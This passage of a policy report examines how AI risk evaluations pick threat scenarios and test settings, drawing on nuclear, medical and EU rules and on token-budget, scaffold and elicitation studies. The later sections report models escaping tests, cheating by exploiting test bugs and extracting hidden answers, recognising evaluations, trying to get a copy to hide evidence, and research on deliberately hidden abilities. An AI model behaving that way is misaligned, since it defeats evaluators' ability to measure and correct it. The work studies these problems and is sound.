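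The proposal in *Dark Speculation* should also be tested by comparison. One group would imagine and price scenarios together, another would keep the two tasks separate, and judges would compare their forecasts and count the important cases each had missed. A second team could test a developer's documentation by using it to try to reach the same decision, without speaking to the people who wrote it. If experienced evaluators regularly failed, AI testing would need common training and reporting rules before "reasonable" could work as a professional standard.

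## What safety engineering and AI law count as a reasonable scenario

Actuaries mostly rely on one another to judge whether a scenario is reasonable. In safety engineering, a regulator can also reject a scenario as too mild and refuse permission to operate. Regulators expect widely different levels of severity, from a once-in-10,000-years flood to a patient who ignores the instructions.

### The nuclear design basis

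A design-basis accident is one that a nuclear plant must withstand without endangering the public. The operator proposes which accidents to include, partly from lists in the regulations, and the regulator reviews them before granting a licence. For natural hazards, US rules require designers to start from the most severe events on record in the area and add a margin because the record is short and imprecise. Britain's nuclear regulator instead expects plants to withstand natural hazards so severe that they occur only once in 10,000 years. Engineers then add pessimistic assumptions, such as safety equipment failing just when it is needed.

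Beyond-design-basis accidents are those that could happen but that engineers consider too unlikely to design against in full. Over 40 years, one plant has about a 0.4% chance of a 1-in-10,000-year hazard, but the chance of at least one such hazard among 100 plants on separate sites is about 33%. Operators therefore prepare for these accidents too, with emergency procedures and portable pumps and generators, but they can base the plans on realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones.

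If the regulator thinks the design basis is too weak, it can withhold the licence or order changes. In the US, people who would be affected by a plant can also contest the application at a hearing.

AI developers could divide their scenarios in the same way. Before release, a model would have to pass its tests against a specified attacker, with a margin. For stronger attackers, the developer would need a rehearsed response, such as cutting off access within hours. Developers could then plan for very unlikely cases without letting them block every release. This wouldn't work for models with open weights, because the weights can't be recalled once they are released.

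### The tsunami at Fukushima

When Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) licensed its Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s, it assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. It built four of the six reactors on ground 10 metres above sea level. In 2002 TEPCO recalculated the height with a method from Japan's civil engineering society and got 5.7 metres, which it raised to 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant and disabled most of its backup power, and three reactors melted down.

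TEPCO based its figures on recorded earthquakes, but in 2002 a government panel warned that a major tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-east coast, including the part near Fukushima that had no record of one. According to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *TEPCO knew waters could reach 15 meters* (2011), TEPCO estimated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres, but did not use the estimate in its countermeasures. In June 2009, a tsunami specialist from a government institute asked a regulatory panel why it had ignored new evidence of a huge tsunami in the ninth century. TEPCO showed the regulator its higher estimates on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake.

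The lower figure was also weak by TEPCO's own estimate. *Lessons from Fukushima*, a report by Greenpeace International, which campaigns against nuclear power, cites a 2007 study in which a TEPCO team put the chance of a tsunami of 6 metres or more at 10% over 50 years. That is about once in 475 years, or 21 times as often as the British limit of once in 10,000 years. Over a 40-year life, the plant would have had about an 8% chance of a wave higher than its defences were designed for.

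The chairman of NAIIC, the Japanese parliament's independent commission, called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen. The commission blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulators. The regulators could have objected to the 5.7-metre tsunami estimate, but that power was of little use because they depended on the industry they supervised.

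The government's Investigation Committee criticised the lack of preparation for a severe accident caused by a tsunami. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, which gives its final conclusions, compares Fukushima Daiichi with its neighbour, Fukushima Daini, which the tsunami also hit. At Daini, staff checked that a replacement water supply worked before they switched to it. At one Daiichi reactor, staff shut down the emergency cooling pump before they had a replacement ready, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours. Better preparation for accidents beyond the design basis might therefore have reduced the damage even with the same sea wall.

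TEPCO maintained that the 15-metre figure was only a trial calculation based on a hypothetical earthquake. Japanese courts have been more sympathetic to that defence than the parliamentary commission was. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of two former executives, and the Tokyo High Court overturned an order for former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. Hindsight also makes the warning look clearer than it was, because an inquiry studies the forecast that came true rather than the others a plant receives.

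But TEPCO could have acted without being sure the estimate was right. It could have made the generators and electrical equipment watertight for far less than the cost of a 15-metre wall. Instead, it in effect waited for experts to agree before it would treat the adverse case as real. An AI developer makes the same choice if it leaves out a threat scenario because nobody has yet shown that an attacker can carry it out.

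### Foreseeable misuse of medical devices

ISO 14971, the international standard that manufacturers of medical devices follow, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the manufacturer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The misuse may be deliberate or accidental, and the user may be a professional or a patient at home. An example is a patient who reuses a disposable needle to save money.

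The manufacturer lists the misuses, identifies the hazards that follow from each one, and sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must decide whether to include a case by how predictable the behaviour is. The standard sets no minimum severity for including a case and no probability below which a manufacturer may ignore one. Regulators can object, and in Europe independent certification bodies also check the file for riskier devices. The manufacturer must keep collecting information after sale and reopen its analysis if people misuse the device in a way it did not expect.

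The EU's AI Act uses a similar definition for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. By this standard, an evaluator could hardly leave out jailbreaks, because users have tried them on every major model. A new kind of attack is harder to include, since nobody has tried it yet. July's Hugging Face breach also fits the medical definition poorly, because no user asked for it.

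### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call this reducing risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may stop reducing a risk only when the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

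Suppose an explosion that would kill 20 people has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year at a plant that will run for 25 years. The expected number of deaths over that period is 0.05. If the employer values preventing a death at £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would justify spending up to £100,000 to prevent the explosion. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) has suggested that for high risks the cost may need to be as much as ten times the benefit before it is grossly disproportionate. At that ratio, the employer would have to install a £600,000 safeguard that the ordinary comparison would reject.

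In the earlier worst-case example, a developer should take precautions if the probability of danger is above 1%. A disproportion factor of ten would lower that cut-off to 0.1%.

The employer chooses the scenarios, but inspectors can order improvements, and in a prosecution the employer must prove that it could not reasonably have done more. ALARP mainly governs how much to spend on a scenario once it is on the list. HSE also sets limits that apply whatever the cost. In guidance from 2001, it regarded an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. California's AI law also uses a threshold of 50 deaths, but it doesn't specify how unlikely such an event must be.

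### The UK government's reasonable worst case

The British government plans for emergencies using "reasonable worst-case scenarios". Each describes the worst plausible form of a danger, excluding highly unlikely variations. The department responsible for a danger writes the scenario, the Cabinet Office coordinates the work, and outside experts comment on it. Officials then estimate how likely the scenario is to occur within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for deliberate attacks. They plot this likelihood against the expected impact in the National Risk Register.

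The full assessment is secret. Members of the public see only a shortened register, and they cannot appeal against a scenario they think is too mild. Parliamentary committees can criticise the method, but usually only afterwards.

The 2017 register shows how much can depend on which scenario officials consider reasonable. Its scenario for pandemic influenza had up to 750,000 deaths, but its scenario for other new infectious diseases had up to 100. Covid-19, which belonged to the second group, killed more than 200,000 people in Britain. Officials had considered a pandemic that deadly, but only for influenza. The public inquiry into the pandemic recommended in 2024 that the government stop relying on a single scenario for each danger and assess a wider range. An AI developer that tests one severe biological scenario and one mild cyber scenario could similarly underestimate the cyber risk.

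### A survey of five industries

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, compared how the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, financial and submarine industries model risk. They define risk modeling as setting out the steps from a hazard to a harm and then estimating how likely and severe the harm would be.

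They found that all five industries combine deterministic and probabilistic methods. A deterministic rule requires a plant to survive a listed event, however unlikely. A probabilistic analysis estimates the chances of many accidents, including combinations of events that aren't on the list. Mature industries also often require modeling and tie it to international standards.

The probabilities can mislead if they ignore causes that the steps share. Suppose each of two backup generators has a 1% chance of failing when a plant loses mains power. If the failures are independent, both will fail in 0.01% of cases. But if there is also a 0.2% chance that whatever cut the mains flooded both generators, the chance of losing both rises to about 0.21%, 21 times as high. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled several backups.

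For AI, Touzet and colleagues suggest that regulators require developers to model scenarios in this way. Independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the estimated risk with limits they had set in advance. A capability score would be only one input to the estimate, because it doesn't measure how likely a harm is or how large it would be. The risk models would also provide evidence for safety cases.

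Touzet and colleagues also want AI to have deterministic guarantees against the most severe harms, which is much harder. An engineer can use a reactor vessel's design to calculate how much load it will bear. Nobody can yet do the equivalent for a large AI model, because training produces its internal workings and no engineer specifies them. The paper therefore calls for research into provably safe systems. Until that research succeeds, a developer can guarantee some things about the model's surroundings, such as that a test machine has no physical network connection, but not how the model will behave.

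The survey is good evidence of what other industries do, but weaker evidence that the same methods would make AI safer. Those industries became safer for several reasons, and Touzet and colleagues call modeling only "part of the explanation". They also leave policymakers to set the limits on acceptable risk, so how severe a scenario must be remains an open question.

### Scenarios under the EU Code of Practice

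The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a legal rule on how to choose scenarios. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties apply to developers whether they sign or not. The Commission's list of signatories, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

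That chapter concerns systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk, meaning scenarios that are suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing it. This requirement also covers the number of scenarios and their level of detail. A scenario only has to be one in which the risk "might materialise", and the code sets no minimum severity or probability.

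The Code requires signatories to consider outside attackers who might steal a model when they plan their security. These include a team comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and good existing infrastructure. The Code has no equivalent description of the people who might misuse a model, so developers write their own.

Signatories must also keep a safety margin that accounts for later improvements in capability, under-elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments and the chance that safeguards fail. The Code doesn't set its size. Before release, the developer sends the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, a report that justifies the margin and states the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The AI Office can therefore object to a scenario or a margin. The public sees at most a summary,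 so it is hard for anyone else to notice a missing case. Signatories must separately forecast when capability growth will bring models to higher risk levels.

### Two demands on elicitation

Appendix 3 requires signatories to use state-of-the-art techniques to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". Their elicitation must "at least" match the abilities of the misuse actors in their scenarios and the tools they expect people to use with the model.

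Suppose a developer's scenario involves a criminal gang with a small budget and a public scaffold, and the model solves 30% of the cyber tasks with those settings. It solves 45% with the settings ordinary customers get in the developer's own coding product, which has a better scaffold and runs many attempts in parallel. A fine-tuned version that never refuses, with the best scaffold the staff can build, solves 60%. If the danger level is 50%, the model passes when the developer matches the gang's or the customers' settings, and fails when the developer tries to minimise under-elicitation.

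The words "at least" suggest that matching is only a minimum, so the 60% should count. A developer could still argue for stopping lower, because Samwald and colleagues define elicitation as measuring the abilities that "can likely be attained" and want scrutiny to be proportionate to the risk. If only the developer's own staff could produce the 60% result, the developer might say that no attacker was likely to attain it. The Code therefore doesn't settle the disagreement between people who favour worst-case tests and people who favour realistic attackers.

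The minimum effort also depends on the scenario. If the developer replaces the gang with a lone beginner, it has a less capable attacker to match, and the only check on that decision is whether the scenario is "appropriate". Time may also limit the effort. Samwald and colleagues suggest that at least 20 business days is enough for most evaluations, but a patient attacker could spend a year.

The Code requires the developer's report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model, and to describe how staff elicited the model's capabilities. An official can then see the gap between the two figures and ask why the developer relied on the lower one.

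### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

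Later that month, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring of models after release. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that the Commission was building its own secure environments for testing advanced models. Commission staff could then try scenarios that a developer had left out.

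In October by one account and early November by another, the Commission also sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about models that had escaped from tests. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents but that officials still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press.

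By December, the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The AI Act's research exemptions may cover tests on unreleased models, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Commission takes that view, it will have to decide whether the companies should have foreseen that a model under test might attack an outsider. That decision would be its first real ruling on which scenarios a developer may leave out.

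### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess these risks, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks.

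California's law limits which harms developers can ignore, but doesn't specify which attacker to assume or how hard to try to draw out the model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could test against a weak attacker and still comply, provided it was open about that choice. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to follow much the same approach. Both laws give officials and journalists a published framework to criticise. They also make it easier to punish a developer for misdescribing its practice than for choosing scenarios that are too mild.

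### Finding a norm that suits AI

All of these norms let those responsible for a danger leave out some cases, and all but ALARP depend on a judgement about what is plausible or foreseeable. None of them lets a planner leave out a case merely because it has not happened yet, although TEPCO in effect did so. The norms differ in who has to be convinced. A nuclear operator must convince its regulator before it starts, a British employer may have to convince a court after an accident, and the Californian developer mostly has to convince its readers.

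The nuclear approach has the most demanding standard, but AI has no record of past catastrophes, so a limit of once in 10,000 years would be a guess. Regulators could instead specify how many skilled people, how many months and how much money the attacker has, as the EU Code already does for theft. A developer could test against an attacker with those resources, and outsiders could argue about whether the numbers were too low. Regulators could then use ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) to determine how much the developer must spend on safeguards.

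A trial could show which norm leaves out the fewest important cases. Several teams would write scenarios for the same new model, each under a different norm, and seal their lists. After two years, judges would compare the lists with the misuse and accidents that had occurred. If the teams that listed only predictable misuse had missed much of the serious harm, the medical-device norm would be too weak for AI. If the nuclear-style lists had covered little more of that harm but required far more expensive safeguards, their extra severity would be hard to justify. Catastrophes are too rare for such a trial to settle how well any norm covers them, so regulators would also need to publish the scenarios they reject and their reasons. After a few dozen such decisions, developers would have a much better idea of what "appropriate" means.

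## How much the test settings change the result

Even when a regulator has specified an attacker's skill, time and money, someone has to turn them into a token budget, a scaffold and a scoring rule. In recent tests, changing one setting multiplied one estimate of a model's ability by seven and another by more than 20. In others, it made almost no difference.

### What a larger token budget revealed

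The most systematic evidence is about token budgets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models far more tokens than published tests usually allow and recorded how their performance changed as they used more. AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises the findings, and most of the details are in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* by McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026).

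The researchers tested 12 models on seven benchmarks in cybersecurity, software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, though not every model took every test. They used a simple scaffold. When the record of a run grew long (past 130,000 tokens in the main tests), it replaced the earlier steps with the model's own summary, a technique called compaction. On most benchmarks, models could submit more answers after the first.

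One long run shows the result at every smaller budget. If a model solves a task after 12 million tokens, the researchers count a failure at any budget below 12 million and a success at any budget above it.

AISI's narrow cyber tasks are self-contained challenges in skills such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. About 8% of the tasks took models at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. All ten models tested on them were still improving at the 50-million-token cap.

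AISI also estimated the time horizon at an 80% success rate. For the best models, it rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, it rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so progress looked faster at the higher budget. For models released over the preceding year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If time horizons doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget, they would double about every 2.9 months on a trend 60% steeper. Over six months, they would grow by a factor of about 4.1 instead of 2.4, so a safety margin based on the lower budget would be too small.

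The 14-hour figure is less certain than the direction of the change. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the longest task took experts 12 hours and only six took eight hours or more. AISI had timed few people on those six. AISI also warned that without the cap of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the 14-hour estimate extrapolates beyond the longest one. The rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is better evidence because it lies within the range of the tasks.

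AISI chose a cap of 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, and acknowledges that the resulting scores understate what models can do. The cap is reasonable for a long-running chart, but a developer shouldn't base a release decision on such a score. The trend is steeper at 50 million tokens, which suggests that a low cap can distort the chart too.

### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

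Tasks that take people longer also need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks, AISI looked for the successful run that used the fewest tokens. The number of tokens needed was roughly proportional to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.

If the shortest successful run on a one-hour task uses 2 million tokens, a ten-hour task would need between 10 million and 20 million. Under a cap of 2.5 million, the model has enough tokens for the one-hour task but can't finish the ten-hour one, however capable it is. The evaluator records a failure on either task the same way, but can learn much about the model's ability only from a failure on the one-hour task.

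AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

By the same relationship, a token budget 20 times as large should let a model complete tasks at least 20 times as long. The estimated time horizon rose only sevenfold, so tokens were probably not the only limit. A long task gives a model more chances to make a mistake it can't recover from, and a time horizon requires success 80% of the time. The shortage of long tasks may also have affected the estimate. AISI notes that individual tasks vary widely around the trend and that it has checked the relationship only in cybersecurity and software.

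*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier AISI study with the security firm Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the danger threshold were a 25% success rate, the model would fall below it at the lower budget and exceed it at the higher one. If the pattern continued, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens, so each further gain takes many more tokens than the last.

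### Where extra tokens made little difference

HealthBench is a set of medical questions that a judging model marks against criteria written by doctors. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on it, and all six models' scores levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. Raising the budget to 10 million tokens added only about 0.3 points.

AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. A model answering a medical question has little to check its answer against. McFadyen and colleagues also consider other explanations, including an unsuitable scaffold and a judge that can't recognise better answers. If AISI is right, a token budget that is enough for written biology questions could be much too small for hacking tasks.

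*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found a similar contrast within cybersecurity. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 76.1% of the attack challenges in the Cybench benchmark with a limit of $0.80 per attempt, and 86.4% with $2.10. On a defensive test, which involved investigating a break-in from computer logs, raising the limit from $2.10 to $4.20 improved its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. More spending may therefore help attackers more than defenders, although two benchmarks are too few to establish a general rule.

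The size of a gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that performance on two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points on the same benchmarks, but they started from the largest budgets in common use, about 16 million and 7.3 million tokens. These results are compatible because most of the improvement comes before that many tokens have been used.

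Dividing the token budget differently can also change the result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, models solved 41.7% on average when they spent the whole budget on one run. When the researchers divided the same budget among ten shorter runs and counted a question as solved if any run succeeded, models solved 60.6%. On the software and mathematics benchmarks, dividing the budget added only about 3 to 6 points, and some of the newest models did worse. A report that gives only the number of tokens therefore leaves out how they were divided, which is part of the test setting.

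Letting the model answer more than once within a run also raised scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the software told the model whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it didn't. A hacker usually gets this feedback from the target, because an exploit either works or fails. Someone choosing between laboratory protocols may have no quick way to tell which is correct, so an evaluator who tells the model whether it is right overstates what that person could do.

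On HealthBench, further answers raised performance by 14.2 points, even though larger token budgets barely helped. That figure counts the best answer in each run. Scoring the first or last answer instead lowered results on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench. Models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one, so a real user would need a way to know when to stop.

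### The joint testing exercise

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that national institutes ran together on two open models, identified only as Model E and Model F. The tests were part of a project by institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Commission. On Cybench, Model E reached its token limit in about 81% of its failed runs, while Model F did so in 19%.

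The British, Australian and EU teams ran both models on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 hacking tasks. Each model had ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The teams then changed one setting at a time.

Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens barely improved Model E's success rate, even though its 81% looks like a clear case of under-elicitation. On both benchmarks, additional tokens brought diminishing returns before 1 million. Model E often repeated itself, making exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its runs, compared with 12.4% for Model F. Model F more often used a tool that let it give up, long before its tokens ran out. Reaching the limit is therefore a good reason to repeat a test with a larger budget, but it doesn't prove that the limit caused the failure.

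This result is consistent with AISI's because models differ in how well they use extra tokens. AISI and Irregular found larger gains in models released in November 2025 than in older ones. Models E and F were also weak on Cybench, where they succeeded in only about a tenth of their attempts. The exercise didn't test budgets of 10 million tokens or more, where AISI saw its late successes, but doubling the budget should still have produced a visible gain if these models had followed AISI's pattern. An evaluator can't assume that a budget sufficient for one model will be sufficient for the next.

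Removing either the Python tool or the command-line tool mattered less than the teams expected. Success fell slightly, and the effect was not statistically significant. The models often worked around the missing tool, for example by starting Python from the command line, but this used many more tokens. Without the Python tool, Model E used 13 times as many tokens on InterCode and Model F used 120 times as many. A missing tool could therefore reduce success much more under a tight token limit.

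Adding instructions to reason step by step did not improve results. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, reduced Model E's success but had little effect on Model F's.

The number of attempts had a clearer effect. On about half of the InterCode tasks, each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a single attempt could easily have misrepresented its ability. The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. Five attempts may therefore be enough to estimate an average, but too few to represent an attacker who can keep trying until they succeed.

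Broken tests may explain some of the failures. Seah and colleagues used a language model to search the InterCode transcripts for problems that the tested model had not caused. The search flagged missing, damaged or unsuitable files in about half of the runs, and problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks. Some of these reports may be wrong, but an evaluator should investigate such reports before concluding that a model can't do the work.

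### One model, two scaffolds

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one scaffold and 99.9% with another. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, describes both scaffolds (it calls them "harnesses") in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. With it, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for Astra. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the record when it becomes too long.

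Astra's best scores with the Standard harness and with the Provider Adapter came from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. At the "high" level, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. At "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter, 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness.

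The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, while the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,100. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Extra spending alone would therefore have been a poor substitute for a better scaffold. The games don't directly measure dangerous abilities, but a long cyberattack also requires a model to remember what it has tried.

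Evaluators had some warning before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, describes a similar gain for GPT-5.6 Sol from retained reasoning and compaction. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness. Both settings are in OpenAI's API, so an ordinary attacker with an account might be able to use them too.

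Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports the 99.9% score. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared that figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still eight times Sol's score, so most of the apparent improvement was real. ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result and label them clearly.

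### How to count cheating

METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three very different time horizons from the same runs. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task ruled out. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard scaffold.

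| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as success made the estimate at least 24 times as long as counting it as failure. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far beyond its competitors partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

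The right way to score cheating depends on the threat scenario. In a test of whether a model can automate AI research, stealing the answer is little evidence that it can do the research. Counting the attempt as a failure may still be too harsh, since the model might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. If evaluators are testing whether a model can carry out cyberattacks, finding a hole in the test environment is close to the ability they want to measure. OpenAI's models began the Hugging Face breach while trying to cheat on a test, so scoring such behaviour only as failure could hide an important danger.

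Evaluators can report the score under more than one rule and describe what the model did. They should also check the instructions, because METR believes prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. A sudden fall in cheating may be due to a clearer prompt rather than a change in the model.

### Bringing out hidden abilities

Refusals can hide an ability even when the budget and scaffold are generous. In their attack tests, Kassianik and colleagues ended an attempt at the first refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol refused in 106 of 117 attempts and scored 9.4%, and Claude Fable 5 refused in all of them and scored zero. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, refused less often and scored 79.5%. The ranking shows which product would help with a direct request, but not which model knows most about hacking.

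Fine-tuning can remove refusals and reveal abilities that a model doesn't show in response to ordinary prompts. To test how well it reveals hidden abilities, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. They can train one to perform well when a prompt contains a password and poorly when it doesn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do. Researchers then try to reach that score without the password by fine-tuning the model.

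*The Elicitation Game* compares better prompts, fine-tuning, and activation steering in this way. Activation steering changes a model's internal activity while it is answering. The paper tests these methods on ordinary password-locked models and on a new type that hides the ability more deeply, using circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the internal activity behind a chosen behaviour.

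On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both types of model, but steering did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. Combining methods also seemed to help. The researchers recommend fine-tuning when evaluators have the access to do it.

An earlier study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), found that training on a few good examples often recovered a hidden ability, even if the examples came from a narrow part of the subject. That could help evaluators who have few examples of a dangerous task, or who would rather train on harmless ones. When researchers had no examples but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

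In these experiments, the researchers hid the ability themselves, so they know when they have recovered all of it. An evaluator who fine-tunes an ordinary model can't tell whether some ability is still hidden. It may also be unclear whether the training uncovered a skill or taught a new one. A few examples are unlikely to teach a complex skill, so a large improvement after brief training suggests that the skill was already there. For a model with public weights, the distinction hardly matters, because an attacker could do the same training. If long training adds very little, as in the gpt-oss team's cyber tests, a large hidden ability is less likely but still possible.

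A model may also hold back without being trained to, or behave differently because it recognises a test. Either would make a low score misleading, however many tokens the evaluator allowed. METR saw substantial signs that GPT-5.6 Sol understood its situation and reasoned about the test environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

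This evidence shows that a current model can sometimes recognise a test, but not that it deliberately scored below its ability. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the misbehaviour, but is concerned that later models might appear better behaved because they have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance by fine-tuning the model, making tests resemble normal use, and comparing test scores with its performance in actual use. They can also read the model's reasoning, which is more informative if the developer hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look acceptable. None of these checks would be conclusive on its own.

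### What an attacker could afford

AISI paid only about $10 for an average run with a limit of 50 million tokens, and less than $60 for the most expensive one. Irregular's hardest challenges cost nearly $100 per run. An attacker could therefore make 100 average AISI runs for about $1,000. One recent model used a billion tokens on a software project that would take an engineer weeks. Even that many tokens would cost less than $1,200 at the rate of AISI's most expensive run, assuming that run used all 50 million.

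Criminal gangs and many individuals can easily pay such prices, so a low token cap mainly represents an attacker who gives up early. People who want tests to match realistic attackers therefore have as much reason to ask for large token budgets as people who want to test the worst case.

Cost is also a weak excuse for developers. Running AISI's 71 narrow cyber tasks five times each at $10 per run would cost about $3,550 per model. Larger task sets, more repetitions and long simulated attacks would cost more, but a company preparing to release a frontier model could still afford them, though a small outside evaluator might not be able to.

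Irregular suggests using the cost per success (the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes) to choose a budget. In a hypothetical test with 100 attempts at each of three budgets, the smallest budget costs $1 per attempt and produces one success, so each success costs $100. The middle budget costs $8 per attempt and produces 20 successes, at $40 each. The largest costs $25 per attempt and produces 25 successes, at $100 each.

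The middle budget is the best choice for a criminal who wants to attack many targets cheaply. An attacker who cares about one particular hospital or power company would pay $100 for a success, so the evaluator should also test the largest budget. The cheapest success is a reasonable guide to ordinary crime but can understate the danger from someone intent on severe harm.

Some settings, such as a low-refusal version of the model or full control over fine-tuning when the weights are secret, are much harder for an attacker to obtain than extra tokens. An evaluator may also know the correct answers to a test when the attacker would not. These settings belong in scenarios about theft, insiders or open weights, and in any test of what the model could do if its safeguards failed. But they overstate what a member of the public could do with a well-guarded product.

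Experts' scaffolds reach attackers more easily, so an evaluator who includes only today's public tools should set a date for repeating the test.

### When the settings are good enough

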